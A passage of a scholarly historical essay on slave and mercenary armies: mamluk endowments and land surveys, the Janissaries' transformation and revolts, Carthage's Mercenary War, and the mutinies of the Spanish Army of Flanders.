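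That century of family rule is one reason to be careful with the word "Mamluk". Van Steenbergen, in *Trajectories of State Formation across Fifteenth-Century Islamic West-Asia*, writes of the "so-called Mamluk Sultanate of Cairo", and the research projects behind the book studied the sultanate's "Mamlukisation". On this view, the state became more thoroughly mamluk over time, and historians who treat the whole period as a single system project fifteenth-century customs onto the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. The objection has merit, since the regular removal of sultans' sons, for instance, belongs mainly to the period after 1382. But the sultanate imported slave soldiers and paid them with land grants both before and after that date, and these practices kept military power out of the hands of the population.

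### How mamluks turned public land into family property

Excluding sons helped to keep the corps foreign, but it also meant that a successful mamluk could not leave his rank or his villages to his children, and the state might confiscate any other property he left them. Blaydes argues that mamluks provided for their children in ways that reduced the regime's revenue, and that this loss eventually left the sultanate open to conquest.

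Commanders usually passed wealth to their descendants through a *waqf*, a religious endowment. A commander could return his land grant to the army office, buy the same land from the treasury as private property with a judge's approval, and then endow it to support a mosque, a school or some other pious purpose. As founder, he chose the beneficiaries, so he could name his descendants as hereditary administrators and assign them part of the income. The state could seize private property fairly easily, but religious law gave endowments some protection. *Mamluks, Property Rights, and Economic Development* (Blaydes 2019) describes endowments as a way around the bargain between the sultan and his slave soldiers, under which land was held in common.

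Each endowment benefited one family by using land that could have paid soldiers, a loss shared by the whole corps. A mamluk whose sons could never join the corps had little reason to worry about its finances after his death. The sultans and leading amirs were best placed to stop the practice, but they were among those who gained most from it.

Blaydes tests the argument with two land surveys, from 1376 and 1480, compiled by the fifteenth-century official Ibn al-Gi'an. Many villages appear under more than one type of ownership, and the surveys do not show how much land belonged to each, so she gives a range for each type. The lower figure covers villages with only that type, and the upper figure includes every village where it appears. The table gives her main results in thousands of feddans (one feddan is about 0.64 hectares).

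| Type of holding | 1376 | 1480 |
|---|---|---|
| Iqta grants | 692–834 | 65–823 |
| Religious endowments | 76–143 | 162–806 |
| Private property | 31–101 | 21–617 |
| Bedouin | 29–132 | 47–218 |
| Amirs | 97–251 | 56–143 |
| Named or titled individuals | 1,018–1,159 | 578–617 |
| The sultan's own land | 249–284 | 25–94 |
| Bureau that paid the Royal Mamluks | 2–4 | 336–394 |
| State treasury | Not listed | 125–143 |

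Endowments certainly spread, since even the lowest estimate for 1480 is higher than the highest for 1376. Villages that consisted only of land grants (iqta) almost disappeared, but the total area of villages with some iqta land hardly changed. If a commander had endowed one field in a large iqta village, the whole village would have been counted as mixed. The surveys therefore show that endowments and private property had reached most of the old iqta villages, but not how much land the army had lost in them.

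The last three rows show that the sultan's own land shrank, while the holdings of the bureau that paid his personal troops, the Royal Mamluks, grew from almost nothing to more than 336,000 feddans. Together the sultan, this bureau and the treasury held at most 288,000 feddans in 1376 and at least 486,000 in 1480. Blaydes attributes the growth of the bureaus to the loss of iqta land, which meant the state had to pay more of its soldiers a monthly wage. That may be right, but it also means that the government kept some of the land that left the iqta system. The figures are stronger evidence that the old way of paying the army broke down than that the state as a whole lost its land.

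Blaydes also examines which villages changed, using 503 places that were purely iqta land in 1376. By 1480 about half had become a mixture of iqta and endowment, and large villages were far more likely to have done so. With distance from water and from Cairo held at their averages, the predicted probability rises from 16 per cent for a village of 145 feddans to 84 per cent for one of 8,000. She infers that commanders could not take over the most valuable villages whole and carved pieces out of them instead. Size alone would account for part of this result, since a bigger village has more land to divide and so more chances of acquiring a second owner. Her statistical model also explains little of the variation between villages.

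Plague and the loss of trade may also explain the sultanate's money troubles. The Black Death reached Egypt in 1347, and fewer peasants meant less tax. Blaydes argues that the worst outbreak came almost thirty years before the first survey, so it is unlikely to explain changes after 1376. But plague kept returning and could have held the population down for generations. Portuguese ships reached India in 1498 and began to take over the spice trade that had enriched the sultans. Blaydes accepts that the loss of trade probably made the crisis worse. However, it came after the second survey, so it cannot have caused the spread of endowments that the survey recorded.

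### The Ottoman conquest and the end of the mamluks

Netchev's (2022) *Map of the Mamluk Sultanate of Egypt c. 1330* records that the Ottoman sultan Selim I defeated the mamluks at Marj Dabiq in Syria in 1516 and at al-Ridaniyya, outside Cairo, in 1517. The Ottomans used field guns and handguns far more effectively than the mamluks, whose army was built around expert horsemen. Khayr Bey, the mamluk governor of Aleppo, also deserted his sultan at Marj Dabiq, and Selim later made him governor of Egypt. A richer sultanate might have bought more guns, but the extra money would not have made its amirs trust one another.

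Selim abolished the sultanate but kept many mamluks in Ottoman service. Their households went on importing boys from the Caucasus, and by the eighteenth century mamluk leaders again dominated Egypt under a nominal Ottoman governor. A French army under Napoleon defeated them in 1798 but left in 1801. In the struggle that followed, Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer who had come to Egypt with a largely Albanian force, became governor in 1805. Religious scholars and crowds in Cairo helped raise him to power, a rare case of townspeople influencing the choice of ruler. In 1809 he exiled their leader, Umar Makram.

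On 1 March 1811 Muhammad Ali invited the mamluk leaders to the Cairo citadel for a ceremony in honour of his son, who was about to lead a campaign in Arabia. As the mamluks left through a narrow passage, his soldiers closed the gate and opened fire, killing several hundred men. His troops hunted down others in the provinces.

Muhammad Ali tried to build an army of slaves before he conscripted his subjects. His Albanian troops had mutinied in 1815 when he tried to train them in the European manner, so in 1820 he sent an expedition into Sudan to capture slaves for a new army. Thousands of the captives died. In 1822 he began to conscript Egyptian peasants, whom he had been reluctant to take from the fields. Many fled their villages, and some cut off a finger or blinded an eye to escape service. When Upper Egypt revolted in 1824, some of the new conscripts joined the rebels, but most obeyed orders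 and helped to crush a rising of people like themselves.

By the 1830s Muhammad Ali had an army of more than 100,000 men. Most were conscripts, and their Turkish-speaking officers kept Egyptians out of the higher ranks. Conscription did not quickly bring the peasants more rights. But in 1881 Ahmad Urabi, a colonel from an Egyptian village, led his troops to the palace and demanded a parliament. The ruler, Muhammad Ali's great-grandson Tawfiq, gave way, but British troops occupied the country the following year.

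## The Janissaries, from slave corps to hereditary townsmen

The Ottoman sultans, who conquered Egypt in 1517, had a slave infantry of their own, the Janissaries, and took many of them as boys from Christian families inside the empire. Unlike the mamluks, the Janissaries brought their sons into the corps. Other Muslim townsmen followed, and by the eighteenth century many of the men who called themselves Janissaries were shopkeepers and artisans. The sultans no longer had a force of outsiders. Aysel Yıldız (2017), in *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions*, counts about 19 uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826, six of which ended with the sultan's deposition.

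### Boys from the sultan's own provinces

The Janissary corps dates from the second half of the fourteenth century. Ottoman chroniclers say that officials told the sultan he had a right to a fifth of all captives, and that he formed his share into a "new troop". The Turkish for this, *yeni çeri*, gave English the word "Janissary". Linda Darling, who retells the story in *The Janissaries* (Spyropoulos 2025), finds that most early Janissaries were prisoners of war and other captives. The sultans then added the devshirme, a levy of boys from Christian families under Ottoman rule.

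Every few years officers toured the villages, first in the Balkans and later also in Anatolia. They picked out healthy boys, mostly in their teens, and often took about one from every forty households. They were supposed to spare a family's only son and any boy who had already married, so some parents arranged early weddings. The boys converted to Islam and became the sultan's slaves. The levy was hard to justify, because Islamic law did not allow a Muslim ruler to enslave Christians who lived under his protection, but it lasted for more than two centuries.

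The Ottomans called the novices *acemi*, a word for foreigners, although these boys were the sultan's own subjects. Their upbringing in another language and religion cut them off from their families, though not always completely. Sokollu Mehmed, a Bosnian village boy who rose through the palace to become grand vizier (the sultan's chief minister), helped restore the Serbian patriarchate in 1557, and a relative of his became its head.

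The most promising boys went to the palace schools. Most of the others spent several years with Turkish farmers in Anatolia, where they learned the language and got used to hard work. They then laboured as novices in Istanbul's shipyards and on its building sites until the corps had a vacancy. Janissaries lived in barracks and ate with their regiment. A colonel's title meant "soup-maker", and a regiment declared a mutiny by overturning its cauldron. The treasury paid the men in silver every three months, so they did not depend on a nobleman or a village for their living.

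Custom barred serving Janissaries from practising a trade or marrying. Hülya Canbakal and Aysel Yıldız, in Spyropoulos's volume, find no reliable evidence that the sultans ever formally banned marriage, and some Janissaries did marry early in the corps' history. Later writers nevertheless believed that there had been a ban and that Selim I (1512–1520) had relaxed it for some officers and older soldiers.

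### How the soldiers became shopkeepers

The corps began to grow quickly in the late sixteenth century, when the sultans needed more infantry for long wars against Iran and the Habsburgs. Yılmaz (2011), in *The Economic and Social Roles of Janissaries*, explains that a man could learn to use a firearm in a short time, so the government no longer had to train every soldier from boyhood. It began to accept Muslim subjects alongside the levied boys.

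| Date | Size of the corps | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1527 | 7,883 | Darling, including novices |
| Mid-sixteenth century | About 13,000 | Yılmaz |
| Early seventeenth century | 35,000, rising to 40,000 | Yılmaz |
| 1660 | 53,849 | Darling, including novices |
| About 1779 | About 132,000 | Spyropoulos, names on the payroll |

The treasury could not afford so many soldiers. In 1585–86 the government cut the silver content of the akçe, the coin it paid them in, and the price of a gold piece rose from about 60 akçes to 120. Yılmaz writes that pay fell so low that some Janissaries took up trades to support themselves. The barracks were also too small for the larger corps, and many men settled among civilians.

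More Janissaries also had families to support. Canbakal and Yıldız used estate records from six provincial cities to compare soldiers with their neighbours. About 49 per cent of the Janissaries who died there between 1626 and 1725 had married, compared with 62 per cent of those who died in the following century. Among other men, the share was above 80 per cent in both periods. The sample includes only 40 Janissaries from the first period and 99 from the second, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the Janissaries' family lives were becoming more like those of their neighbours.

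Janissaries wanted places for their sons, and powerful men wanted places for their protégés. The government created special units to admit such recruits. Koçi Bey, a palace servant who had himself come through the levy, complained in 1630 that outsiders had corrupted the corps. He gave several accounts of how they first got in, without reconciling them. One blamed the entertainers at a royal circumcision festival in 1582. Darling found large numbers of Muslim-born Janissaries in the corps' salary registers throughout the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The change was therefore slower than Koçi Bey claimed, and much of it was official policy. From the 1630s the government largely abandoned the levy because it had plenty of volunteers.

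Craft guilds at first resisted soldiers who ignored their rules, but this did not last. *When grocers, porters and other riff-raff become soldiers* (Sunar 2009) cites Eunjeong Yi's finding that 18 of the 37 Istanbul guilds that brought collective cases to court in the 1660s had members with military titles. In the 1790s, the government made Istanbul's workers vouch for one another. The resulting lists cover about 44,000 people, and Cengiz Kırlı, writing in Spyropoulos's volume, identifies 3,542 of them as Janissaries. They ran about one in six of the city's shops and more than 40 per cent of its coffeehouses. Of more than 7,500 workers whose lodgings the clerks noted, only 19 lived in the Janissary barracks. Kırlı thinks he has undercounted the Janissaries because many clerks left out military titles, although men in other corps also held the most common title he relies on.

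Janissary regiments also had common funds, which lent money, and in late seventeenth-century Istanbul some regiments traded in coffee and slaves. İrfan Kokdaş and Yahya Araz find regimental funds making loans in Vidin, on the Danube, where the administrators took collateral and had political influence in the capital to back them up. Unlike a mamluk's family endowment, a regimental fund kept wealth in the regiment and gave its members another reason to stick together.

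### Pay certificates and protection

Each Janissary on the payroll had a certificate that entitled him to his wages. By the eighteenth century these certificates were widely traded. Officers concealed the deaths of soldiers and sold their pay to outsiders, and one investor could hold several certificates. The government counted every holder as an active soldier unless he had retired or was disabled. Baron de Tott, a French officer who knew the Ottoman army well, wrote in 1784 that the state paid 400,000 Janissaries but could assemble barely 20,000. Spyropoulos treats these numbers as educated guesses and thinks the larger one includes men who served only during wars.

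Membership was valuable even without the wages, because Janissaries paid fewer taxes and their officers claimed the right to judge them. In 1709 a colonel in Damascus illegally enrolled two peasants, and fifteen of their relatives then refused to pay tax, saying they were now related to Janissaries. In 1789 an official in the Anatolian town of Bolu told the government that he could not recruit infantry there because all the inhabitants were already Janissaries.

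The corps protected some non-Muslims too, though less dependably. In 1742 the grand vizier's men arrested the servant of a Jewish merchant who worked for the Janissary commander. As they led him past a guard post, he told the Janissaries there whom he belonged to, and they took him from his captors. The vizier demanded him back, without success. In 1811 an Armenian miller called on the 31st regiment for help, but bystanders beat him when they realised that he was a Christian, and the sultan ordered his execution.

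### The revolts, from 1589 to 1808

In the first great revolt of this period, in 1589, Janissaries marched on the palace because the treasury was paying them in debased coin. They demanded the heads of the chief treasurer and of Mehmed Pasha, a favourite of the sultan whom they held responsible. Murad III had both men killed. The currency remained unstable until the 1640s, by Yılmaz's account, but the soldiers had learned that a sultan would give up his ministers to save himself.

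In 1622 the Janissaries feared for their future as a corps. Osman II, who was seventeen, blamed them for a disappointing campaign against Poland the year before. When he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, they suspected that he really meant to recruit a rival army in Anatolia and Syria. Baki Tezcan (2010), in *The Second Ottoman Empire*, notes that most of the empire's jurists also opposed the journey. The rebels demanded that Osman stay and surrender several advisers, including the grand vizier. He resisted for too long, and on 19 May they enthroned his uncle Mustafa I. Osman's captors strangled him the next evening. His death ended the plan for a new army, but it horrified many people in the provinces, and the governor of Erzurum, in eastern Anatolia, led a revolt against the Janissaries in his name.

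The revolt of 1703 drew a broader crowd. Armourers in Istanbul mutinied over late pay, and Janissaries, religious students and artisans joined them. They wanted to remove the chief mufti, Feyzullah, who had filled the best judicial posts with his relatives. They also wanted Mustafa II to bring the court back from Edirne, because its absence hurt trade in Istanbul. When they marched on Edirne, the sultan's troops changed sides. Mustafa lost his throne to his brother Ahmed III, the rebels killed Feyzullah, and the court returned to Istanbul.

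Patrona Halil, a Janissary who dealt in second-hand clothes, led the rising of 1730, which Kırlı traces to a coffeehouse. Iran had inflicted defeats on the empire, and tradesmen resented new taxes. The rebels demanded the grand vizier and other ministers. Ahmed III had the vizier strangled, but still had to give up the throne to his nephew Mahmud I, who cancelled some of the taxes and had Patrona killed within two months. The historian Robert Olson argued that when another uprising broke out in 1731, the artisans supported Mahmud because he had given them economic guarantees. Sunar objects that by then the artisans and the Janissaries overlapped too much to be separated so neatly. When a crowd began attacking shops in 1740, the Janissaries quickly suppressed the riot. Sunar suggests that the rioters were hungry migrants, and that the Janissaries were protecting shopkeepers to whom they had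 close ties.

The best-documented revolt took place in May 1807 and lasted four days. Selim III had spent fifteen years building the New Order, an army on European lines with its own treasury. According to Yıldız, auxiliary troops in the forts on the Bosporus heard a rumour that they would have to wear the New Order's uniform. They killed a commander and marched on the city, where other soldiers and civilians joined them. Selim abolished the New Order and let the rebels kill eleven statesmen. They then demanded that his cousin Mustafa replace him, and Mustafa IV became sultan.

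The following year Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, a provincial magnate from the Danube, marched on Istanbul to restore Selim. Mustafa IV's men killed Selim first, so Alemdar enthroned Mahmud II and made himself grand vizier. He began to raise a new force and offered to buy back pay certificates at half their value from people who had no right to them. Within ten days they had given up certificates worth 100,000 akçes. In November the Janissaries attacked him, and he died in the fighting. Mahmud had to disband the new troops, but he kept his throne. He had ordered Mustafa IV's death, so the rebels had no other Ottoman prince to put in his place.

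These revolts suggest that w, the value of continued service in the loyalty condition, had changed. In 1589 w consisted mainly of wages, which a sultan could hope to pay in better coin. By 1807 it also included tax privileges and protection in the marketplace, and a rival army threatened all of these. A revolt was also more likely to succeed by then, because the soldiers had relatives and customers in the streets outside the palace.

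### A decayed army or a check on the sultan?

For much of the twentieth century, historians described the later Janissaries as a ruined army that terrorised the public and blocked reform. İsmail Hakkı Uzunçarşılı, who wrote the standard Turkish history of the corps in 1943, took this view, as did Bernard Lewis in 1961. Sunar argues that these historians had absorbed the opinions of court chroniclers who approved of the corps' destruction. Historians looking for the origins of the Turkish Republic also tended to treat any opponent of a reforming sultan as an enemy of progress. Yıldız makes a similar complaint about accounts of the 1807 revolt. She attributes the revolt to a financial crisis, migration to the capital, and the anger of statesmen whom Selim's circle had shut out of power.

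Tezcan goes further and argues that the Janissaries helped create a form of limited government. Historians treat the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the removal of James II in 1688 as steps towards constitutional rule in England, and he asks why they see the Ottoman depositions of 1648 and 1687 only as signs of decline. The Ottomans had no parliament, but they had a procedure for deposing a sultan. In 1687 the leading jurists met in the mosque of Ayasofya to consider the army's demand that Mehmed IV be removed. The first jurist to agree was the son of the man who had authorised the killing of Mehmed's father in 1648, and his own son took part in the deposition of 1703. Several foreigners who knew the empire also thought that the soldiers restrained its rulers. Adolphus Slade, a British naval officer, called the Janissaries the "legal opposition in the state".

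Cemal Kafadar, whose work influenced Tezcan, had already argued in 1981 that the Janissaries were becoming a social group with economic interests to defend. But he thought their civilian allies were mostly porters, boatmen and fruit sellers, while established guildsmen usually stayed out of revolts unless their livelihoods were at stake. When a building project began in Istanbul, Janissaries would put their regiment's emblem on the site. Kafadar regarded this as extortion, while Donald Quataert, a historian of Ottoman labour, saw it as a foreman negotiating wages for his men. Both may be right, since a gang that controls a site can raise its members' wages and also make the owner pay to avoid trouble.

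Yılmaz's research on seventeenth-century Istanbul supports the view that the corps had a popular base. She finds that soldiers and artisans moved into each other's occupations and protested together. But she also finds that some Janissaries lived in slum-like barracks while others were rich moneylenders, so it is hard to say whose interests the corps represented. Spyropoulos describes members who negotiated their loyalty. During the fighting of 1808, officers shouted at men who drew much of the corps' pay but only stood and watched.

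On this evidence the Janissaries were a real check on the sultan, and a popular one in the sense that many ordinary Muslim men belonged to the corps or depended on it. They could make him dismiss a minister, drop a tax or abandon a new army. But they had no regular way to approve taxes or choose a government, and most of the sultan's subjects had no say in what the corps did. If de Tott's figures are even roughly correct, the older historians were right that the corps was militarily weak. Both this weakness and the corps' political strength came from subjects getting into the army. They gained bargaining power by doing so, and the sultan could not easily send them to war or use them against their neighbours.

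### The destruction of the corps in 1826

Mahmud II waited almost eighteen years after the revolt of 1808. In that time he subdued many of the provincial magnates and appointed loyal Janissary commanders, who got rid of troublemakers. He also promoted jurists who supported him and strengthened the artillery. The Greek revolt that began in 1821 helped him too, because the Janissaries fought poorly while Muhammad Ali's newly drilled Egyptian troops did well.

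In May 1826 Mahmud announced a new unit, the Eşkinci, with 150 men from each of 51 Janissary regiments. He presented it as a reform of the corps and had Janissary officers and leading jurists endorse it in writing beforehand. Some Janissaries enlisted. Others rose on the night of 14 June, a few days after drill began, and overturned their cauldrons. The Eşkinci were too few and too inexperienced to save Mahmud, but the gunners supported him. The jurists declared that he could lawfully fight the rebels, and he brought out the banner of the Prophet and called on Muslims to rally to it, which students and many townsmen did. On 15 June his artillery broke open the main barracks and set them on fire, and the fighting ended within hours.

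The grand vizier had nearly two hundred prisoners brought before him over the next two days, questioned them briefly and sent them to executioners in a cellar under the Sultan Ahmed mosque. Some writers put the total dead at nearly 20,000, but Sunar prefers the court historian Esad Efendi's estimate of five to six thousand. The government also expelled about 20,000 people from Istanbul and closed all 2,076 of the city's coffeehouses.

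Esad Efendi claimed that the public welcomed all this. He was a jurist, and Sunar points out that senior jurists had profited from their alliance with Mahmud. In Edirne the government waited six months before it began executions and exiles, and the governor stationed more than a hundred soldiers in the tanneries because he did not trust the tanners. Sunar also traced 490 Janissaries whom the government executed or exiled. At least 297 had titles showing they were craftsmen or small shopkeepers, among them bakers, locksmiths and carpenters. (His table gives 334, which does not match the counts in his text.) The group had more skilled trades than Kafadar's picture of porters and peddlers suggests, but it was not a random sample, since the government chose whom to punish.

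Mahmud confiscated the regimental funds and founded a new army under his own control. Russia defeated it in 1829, and in 1833, after Muhammad Ali's conscripts had marched deep into Anatolia, Mahmud had to accept Russian troops to protect Istanbul. At home, however, he no longer faced an armed body of townsmen who could force him to change his ministers or abdicate. Quataert argued that the guilds had also lost the only organised group that could defend their privileges. In 1829 the heads of nine Istanbul guilds, including the locksmiths, greengrocers and barbers, apparently criticised the conduct of the war and the decision to abolish the corps. The government accused them of Janissary connections and exiled them.

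## Unpaid soldiers: Carthage and the Spanish Army of Flanders

The Janissaries who revolted in 1589 had been paid, though in debased coin. Carthage in 241 BC and Spain in the 1570s owed their soldiers months or years of back pay. Neither state could settle the debt, so neither could safely send the men home. In the loyalty condition, back pay may at first raise w, because a soldier who deserts loses what his employer owes him, but w falls sharply once he stops believing that the money will come.

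### Carthage, 241–237 BC

Carthage, a trading power on the coast of modern Tunisia, had fought Rome over Sicily for 24 years, largely with hired soldiers. After a naval defeat in 241 BC it gave up the island and agreed to pay Rome 3,200 talents of silver, roughly 80 tonnes, within ten years. It also owed pay to more than 20,000 soldiers from the war. Most of what historians know about the next few years comes from the Greek writer Polybius. He wrote about a century later and meant the story partly as a warning to anyone who employed mercenaries.

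Gesco, the commander in Sicily, shipped the men to Africa in small groups so that the government could pay each group and send it home before the next one landed. But the government was short of money and kept them all in Carthage, hoping they would accept less once they were together. When the soldiers began committing crimes in the city, the government moved them to the town of Sicca and made them take their families and belongings with them. Polybius thought sending the families away was a worse mistake than gathering the soldiers in one place, because the families could have served as hostages.

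The idle soldiers at Sicca added up what their generals had promised them in difficult moments and arrived at enormous sums. Then Hanno, the Carthaginian commander in Africa, came to plead poverty and ask them to give up part of their agreed wages. Libyans were the largest group in the army, which also included Iberians, Gauls, Ligurians, Balearic islanders and men of part-Greek descent. Carthage mixed nationalities so that its soldiers could not easily conspire, but as a result nobody could calm them all at once. Hanno had to speak through their officers, some of whom misunderstood him or deliberately told the men something else. The soldiers marched to Tunis, about 20 kilometres from Carthage.

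The frightened government now conceded almost everything. It agreed to the soldiers' pay, and then to compensation for their lost horses. The soldiers next asked for the value of their overdue grain rations, at the highest price grain had reached during the war. Gesco, whom they trusted, arrived with money and began to pay each nationality in turn.

Spendius and Mathos both had reason to fear a settlement. Spendius was a runaway Roman slave whose master might reclaim him, and Mathos, a Libyan, expected punishment for his part in the unrest. Mathos told the other Libyans that Carthage would take revenge on them alone once the foreigners had gone home. This was plausible, because the Libyans were subjects of Carthage and would remain under its rule. When the Libyans came to demand their overdue pay, Gesco told them to ask their "general" Mathos for it. They seized the money and put Gesco in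 chains.

Mathos then called on the Libyan towns to revolt, and most of them did. During the war with Rome, Carthage had taken half of the peasants' crops and doubled the taxes on the towns. Women who had seen their husbands and fathers arrested for unpaid taxes gave their jewellery to the rebels. Polybius says that these contributions covered the soldiers' arrears and left ample money for a long war. About 70,000 Libyans joined the rebel army. Carthage had paid its soldiers largely out of Libyan taxes, so it had now lost its main source of pay as well as the soldiers.

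Carthage survived partly because it could still find other troops. It armed its own citizens, hired more mercenaries, and gave the command to Hamilcar Barca, who had led the army in Sicily. He began with about 10,000 men and 70 elephants. Naravas, a Numidian nobleman, brought him 2,000 more men, and Hamilcar promised him his daughter in marriage. Hamilcar also let prisoners join his army or go free. The rebel leaders feared this leniency would win over their followers, so they mutilated and killed Gesco and some 700 other captives, after which few rebels could expect a pardon.

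Hiero of Syracuse also sent Carthage what it asked for, because he did not want Rome to be left without a rival. Rome let its merchants supply Carthage and forbade them to supply the rebels. Hamilcar eventually trapped and destroyed a rebel army of more than 40,000, and the last rebel towns surrendered after a war of three years and four months. But Carthage's attempt to save on back pay also led to the loss of Sardinia, where the garrison had mutinied and the troops sent against it had changed sides. Rome took the island and demanded another 1,200 talents.

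### An army that Spain could not afford

Philip II of Spain also ruled the Netherlands, a group of provinces that covered most of modern Belgium and the Netherlands. In 1567 he sent the duke of Alba there with an army to suppress unrest. Alba wanted the provinces to pay for the army. In 1569 he pressed their assemblies to approve new taxes, including a 10 per cent tax on sales of movable goods. The assemblies granted four million florins over two years in place of the most unpopular taxes, and in 1570 and 1571 the provinces covered their own costs.

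Philip then insisted on the 10 per cent tax, which was meant to pay for the soldiers. According to the historian Geoffrey Parker in *El Ejercito de Flandes y el camino Español 1567-1659* (1972), many people who had stayed neutral when William of Orange invaded in 1568 supported him in 1572 because of the tax. Spain needed many more soldiers to fight the revolt that the tax had helped to cause.

The Army of Flanders grew to about 60,000 men on paper. Spaniards, Italians, Germans, Burgundians and men from the British Isles served beside Walloons, who came from the French-speaking south of the Netherlands. Most of the soldiers were mercenaries, as Kattenberg (2016) notes in *Military Rebellion and Reason of State*, but those from Philip's territories were also his subjects. To the people of Holland or Brabant, most of the army was foreign.

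Parker's figures show how far the money fell short.

| Item | Florins |
|---|---|
| Estimated cost of the army per month | 1,200,000 |
| Received from Spain per month, 1572–73 | 300,000 |
| Raised in the Netherlands per month, 1572–73 | Perhaps 300,000 |
| Owed to the soldiers, August 1573 | 7,500,000 |
| Owed to the soldiers, July 1576 | 17,500,000 |

The commanders may have exaggerated the cost, but the debt of July 1576 came to more than fourteen months of the army's full budget. Alba could not reduce the army over the winter because he would have had to pay the men their arrears before dismissing them, so he kept them on unpaid and the debt grew.

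Castile, the richest of Philip's kingdoms, spent at least 80 million florins between 1572 and 1576 and took in no more than 60 million. The shortfall roughly equalled what it sent to the Netherlands. Bankers covered it by lending money in Antwerp, to be repaid in Spain out of future revenue. In September 1575, with too much of that revenue already promised, Philip issued a decree suspending payments to his creditors. The crown usually issued such decrees to convert expensive short-term loans into long-term bonds at lower interest.

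This may have been sensible for the treasury in Castile, but it cut off the army's funds, because bankers would no longer move the king's money north. Luis de Requesens, Alba's successor, complained that even if the king had ten million in gold, he could not send it, because coins sent by sea would be lost and nobody would honour a bill of exchange. The crown took two years to reach a settlement with the bankers. By August 1576 the army had broken up through mutiny and mass desertion. Some of its soldiers had been fighting without a rest since May 1572, and some of these had not been paid once in that time.

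### How a mutiny worked

Parker counts more than 45 mutinies in the Army of Flanders between 1572 and 1607, at least 21 of them after 1596. Many lasted a year or more. The mutinies, which he compares to strikes, followed a regular procedure. They usually started among the worst-paid infantry, who had to win over the rest of their regiment or garrison. The mutineers expelled their officers, although a lieutenant or chaplain could stay if he accepted equality with the poorest pikeman. They then elected a leader, the *electo*, with a small council and a secretary. The *electo* could have a man killed for disobedience, but he could not make an offer to the government without the consent of all the mutineers, who executed him if he negotiated in secret.

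Mutineers in the field next seized a walled town and used it as a base for extorting money. In 1594 the mutineers at Zichem, in Brabant, demanded payments from places up to 50 miles away, including villages beneath the walls of Brussels, the seat of government. In 1591 the citizens of Sint-Truiden formed a guard to protect themselves from another group of mutineers, who destroyed it in battle.

The mutineers' first demand was always full arrears, for dead comrades as well as for themselves. They also wanted a pardon, passports for anyone who wished to leave, and the right to choose a new unit and so escape a hated officer. In 1574 Spanish mutineers asked for a hospital, affordable food and a proper trial before any corporal punishment. If the government agreed but could not pay at once, it gave them a monthly allowance and a town to live in until the money arrived. Clerks worked out what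 each man had earned, and soldiers from his company testified about what he had already received. He then collected his money, often in a church, while his creditors waited outside.

At the siege of Haarlem in December 1572, the Spanish regiments were already owed twenty months' pay. The history of the garrison in Antwerp's citadel suggests how much regular pay mattered. For almost nine years, up to May 1596, its 600 men received nearly all their pay and behaved well. The treasury then sent almost nothing for fifteen months, and the garrison mutinied in August 1598, when it was owed 159,285 florins, about 265 per man.

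Soldiers also mutinied for reasons other than arrears. Parker finds that some units stayed loyal despite being owed a great deal, while others rebelled over trifles when they were owed nothing. Soldiers resented insults from their officers and winters spent in the trenches. Successful mutinies also encouraged others. In 1594 an Italian regiment promptly mutinied after learning that the money promised to it had gone to other Italians who had mutinied.

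The government seldom found force useful against mutineers. In 1573 Alba settled a mutiny at Haarlem, then arrested its leaders despite having pardoned them, and refused to pay the wounded or the heirs of the dead. When the same troops mutinied at Antwerp the next year, they would not accept his successor's word and insisted on a guarantee signed by the king. That mutiny cost about a million florins. In December 1594 government troops drove the mutineers out of Zichem, but the Dutch rebels gave them refuge. Within a month the government was offering the mutineers a town as security for what it owed them.

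Kattenberg follows a mutiny that began at Hamont in December 1599. The Spanish general wanted to crush it but had no troops he could trust to attack their comrades. In March 1600 the government moved about 3,000 mutineers to the small town of Diest, where a clerk wrote in the court register: "What a mutiny is/those who have tasted it, know for sure". With their families and servants, the mutineers numbered some 6,000, or three for every two inhabitants. They bought beer without paying the taxes that usually provided more than half of the town's income, and they stabled horses in one tenant's parlour.

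That summer Archduke Albert, who then governed the Netherlands, needed the mutineers to help fight a Dutch invasion. His general asked them for the "tremendous favour" of their help, and about 2,000 fought at Nieuwpoort. After the defeat they went back to Diest and waited for their money. Settling the mutiny cost roughly 16 per cent of what Madrid sent the army in an average year.

These soldiers had no plan to take power. One group called itself the Republic of Hoogstraten and had its own banners, but its members wanted only their wages. The Turkish commanders at Samarra could reach their caliph and replace him, whereas mutineers in Brabant were hundreds of miles from the king who owed them money, so they took it from the people nearby. The mutinies stopped after 1607, when a truce, good harvests and adequate funds coincided, so it is hard to say how much the money alone contributed.

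### The sack of Antwerp

In July 1576 Spanish soldiers mutinied after capturing Zierikzee, in Zeeland, then marched into Brabant and seized the town of Aalst. The Walloons who had fought beside them at Zierikzee wrote to propose joint action, and a general mutiny seemed close. Parker thinks a wave of hatred for the Spaniards prevented it, along with an offer by the States General, the assembly of the provinces, to pay the army's Netherlandish soldiers itself.

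The government in Brussels had outlawed the Spanish mutineers, and loyal troops and angry civilians hunted them from place to place. On 4 November the mutineers attacked Antwerp, the commercial centre of the Netherlands, in search of safety and money. They took the walls by surprise, plundered the city and killed thousands of people.

Four days later, Holland and Zeeland, which had been in revolt since 1572, signed the Pacification of Ghent with the provinces that had remained under royal government. They agreed to expel the Spanish troops, suspend the laws against heresy and leave a religious settlement for later. Talks had already begun in October, but the sack gave Catholics and Calvinists an urgent reason to reach an agreement. In February 1577 Philip's new governor agreed to send the troops away, and they left that spring.

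The alliance did not last. Religion divided it again, and Spanish troops returned within a year. In 1579 several Walloon provinces made their own peace with Philip on condition that the foreign soldiers leave, but they accepted the soldiers back three years later.

### From recruits to revenue

Hiring soldiers shifts a ruler's dependence from recruits to taxpayers, or to lenders who expect to be repaid from taxes. His subjects may then be able to bargain with him if they control money he cannot easily collect without their cooperation.

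The assemblies of the Netherlands sometimes had that kind of control. The offer of 1576 worked because the States General could raise money and some of the soldiers were willing to change paymasters. In the 1580s the army levied contributions on villages that had no say in the amounts. From 1588 the prince of Parma, the army's commander, let the provincial assemblies replace these contributions with taxes that they approved. By 1591 Flanders was offering 50,000 florins a month and Brabant 45,000, and each assembly managed its own taxes and spent them on the troops in its province. The assemblies gained influence over how soldiers were paid, but they could not end the war by refusing to pay, because in the early seventeenth century the provinces loyal to Spain supported only about a fifth of the army.

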